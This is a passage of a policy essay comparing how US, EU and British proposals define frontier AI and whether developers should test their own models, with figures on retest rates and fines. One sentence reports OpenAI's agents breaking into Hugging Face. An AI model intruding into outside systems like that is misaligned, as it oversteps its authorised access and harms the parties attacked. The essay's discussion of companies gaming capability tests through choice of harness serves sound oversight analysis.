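The U.S. Senate bill has the slowest process for changing its definition. A new definition takes effect only after both chambers pass a resolution approving it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. If that took two years and training methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, a developer could by then match a model at the old threshold with an eighth of the compute.

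The European Commission can move much faster. Under *Article 51*, it may designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training used less compute than the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools a model can reach. A small distilled model with unusual hacking skills could therefore be covered without a rule change, which is a good remedy for the main weakness of compute thresholds.

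Developers have some protection against a bad decision. Under *Article 52*, a developer with new reasons can ask the European Commission for reassessment six months after a designation, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified. Developers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The British draft falls in between. The minister can add a skill such as self-replication to the list only if both Houses vote for it, and cannot change the definition of superintelligence itself. For urgent cases, ControlAI's draft includes an emergency direction, which can halt work on a system for up to six months even if the company has broken no rule. But the minister can use it only when a listed precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, so both Houses would have to vote to add a new skill before the minister could use the direction against it.

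Under the executive order, the decision is quick and secret. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the NSA director designates models using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training models on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. This does limited harm while the scheme is voluntary, since the order rules out mandatory licensing and asks developers, at most, to give the government up to 30 days of early access. The same procedure would be hard to defend in a law that could take a product off the market.

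Definitions need to be updated quickly because AI changes faster than legislatures can rewrite laws. But an official who can redraw a definition needs to be accountable, because they could also use it to punish a company for political reasons, or quietly relax it after lobbying. The sensible balance between speed and accountability depends on what the definition triggers. An agency can reasonably act alone if the result is more testing and paperwork, and a mistake would delay a developer and cost it some money, but elected legislators should set any definition that can send people to prison.

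By that standard, S. 2938 and the British draft each use the procedure that would suit the other. S. 2938 requires a new law before the energy secretary can send another kind of model for testing. The British draft lets a minister use regulations to extend a crime that carries a life sentence. Parliament must approve those regulations, but it normally can't amend them.

### Should developers test their own systems?

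A developer usually knows its model better than anyone else. It has the weights, the training records and the engineers who can build a good harness, and it can test the model during training, before outsiders have anything to examine. A regulator that didn't use the developer's own assessment would need to hire much of the same scarce talent. It might also underestimate the model, which is easy for outside testers to do with a poor harness. Even the EU's system starts with the developer, which must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

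Companies do sometimes report results that are to their disadvantage. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattack, the first model to reach that level under the company's own framework. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

This is evidence that self-assessment can work, but it came from a framework that OpenAI wrote, can revise and applies through its own leadership, with advice from an internal safety group. The delay was also short. OpenAI had reasons to be candid, too. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so another surprise would have been very damaging, and a high rating can help sell a model by advertising its power.

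Nobody outside the company had the power to overrule the rating before the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the US government examined Astra and, according to Brockman, asked for no changes. But the launch did not require the government's approval. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models in August 2026, but only once they are on the market.

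A legal threshold gives developers a reason to want low scores, because a high score brings legal duties. They can get a low score without lying. Suppose a law covers any system that can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a company tries five reasonable harnesses. The system completes 35%, 42%, 48%, 55% and 60% of the tasks. If the company reports the average, 48%, it stays outside the law, even though its best result is above the threshold. It could also stop after the third harness, when its best result is still 48%. Any definition that compares AI with people gives developers more choices of this kind, such as recruiting unusually good humans for the comparison.

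A company may want to tell customers that its model outperforms professionals and tell a regulator that the model falls short of human performance, and honest tests could support both claims. The regulator should at least require the company to explain the difference.

Outside certification has its own problems. Private testers who depend on a developer for access and fees have a reason not to upset it, and government testers may lack staff or face political pressure. Giving more people access to model weights also increases the risk of theft.

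Both bills try to prevent companies from gaming outside tests. S. 2938 would have the government run classified tests using attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals, and arrange third-party and blind evaluations where feasible. The British draft would let inspectors operate a system without the company watching, and forbid the company to keep details of the test. A company could not then tune its model to the questions, but it also could not easily show that a test was faulty. Anyone facing a life sentence because of the result would have a strong claim to see how the inspectors reached it.

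It is probably best for developers to test their models first, under rules that fix the harnesses, the budget and which result counts, and for a regulator to retest some of them. How many it must retest depends on the fine for cheating. If a falsely low score saves a company $50 million and the regulator retests one model in ten, cheating pays unless the fine exceeds $500 million. If the regulator retests half of them, a fine above $100 million is enough. These figures assume that a retest always catches cheating, so real fines would need to be higher.

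Protecting honest reporting would also help. The British draft requires one scheme that lets companies report accidental results without fear of prosecution, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions, and another that protects whistle-blowers. An engineer who knows about the 60% result may be the only person who can tell the regulator about it.

AI companies may soon face the same problem among themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, want companies to agree on limits for superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each move to a higher level of capability. If every company graded its own models, each would have a reason to rate its newest model at the lower level, and a rival that suspected this would have a reason to do the same.
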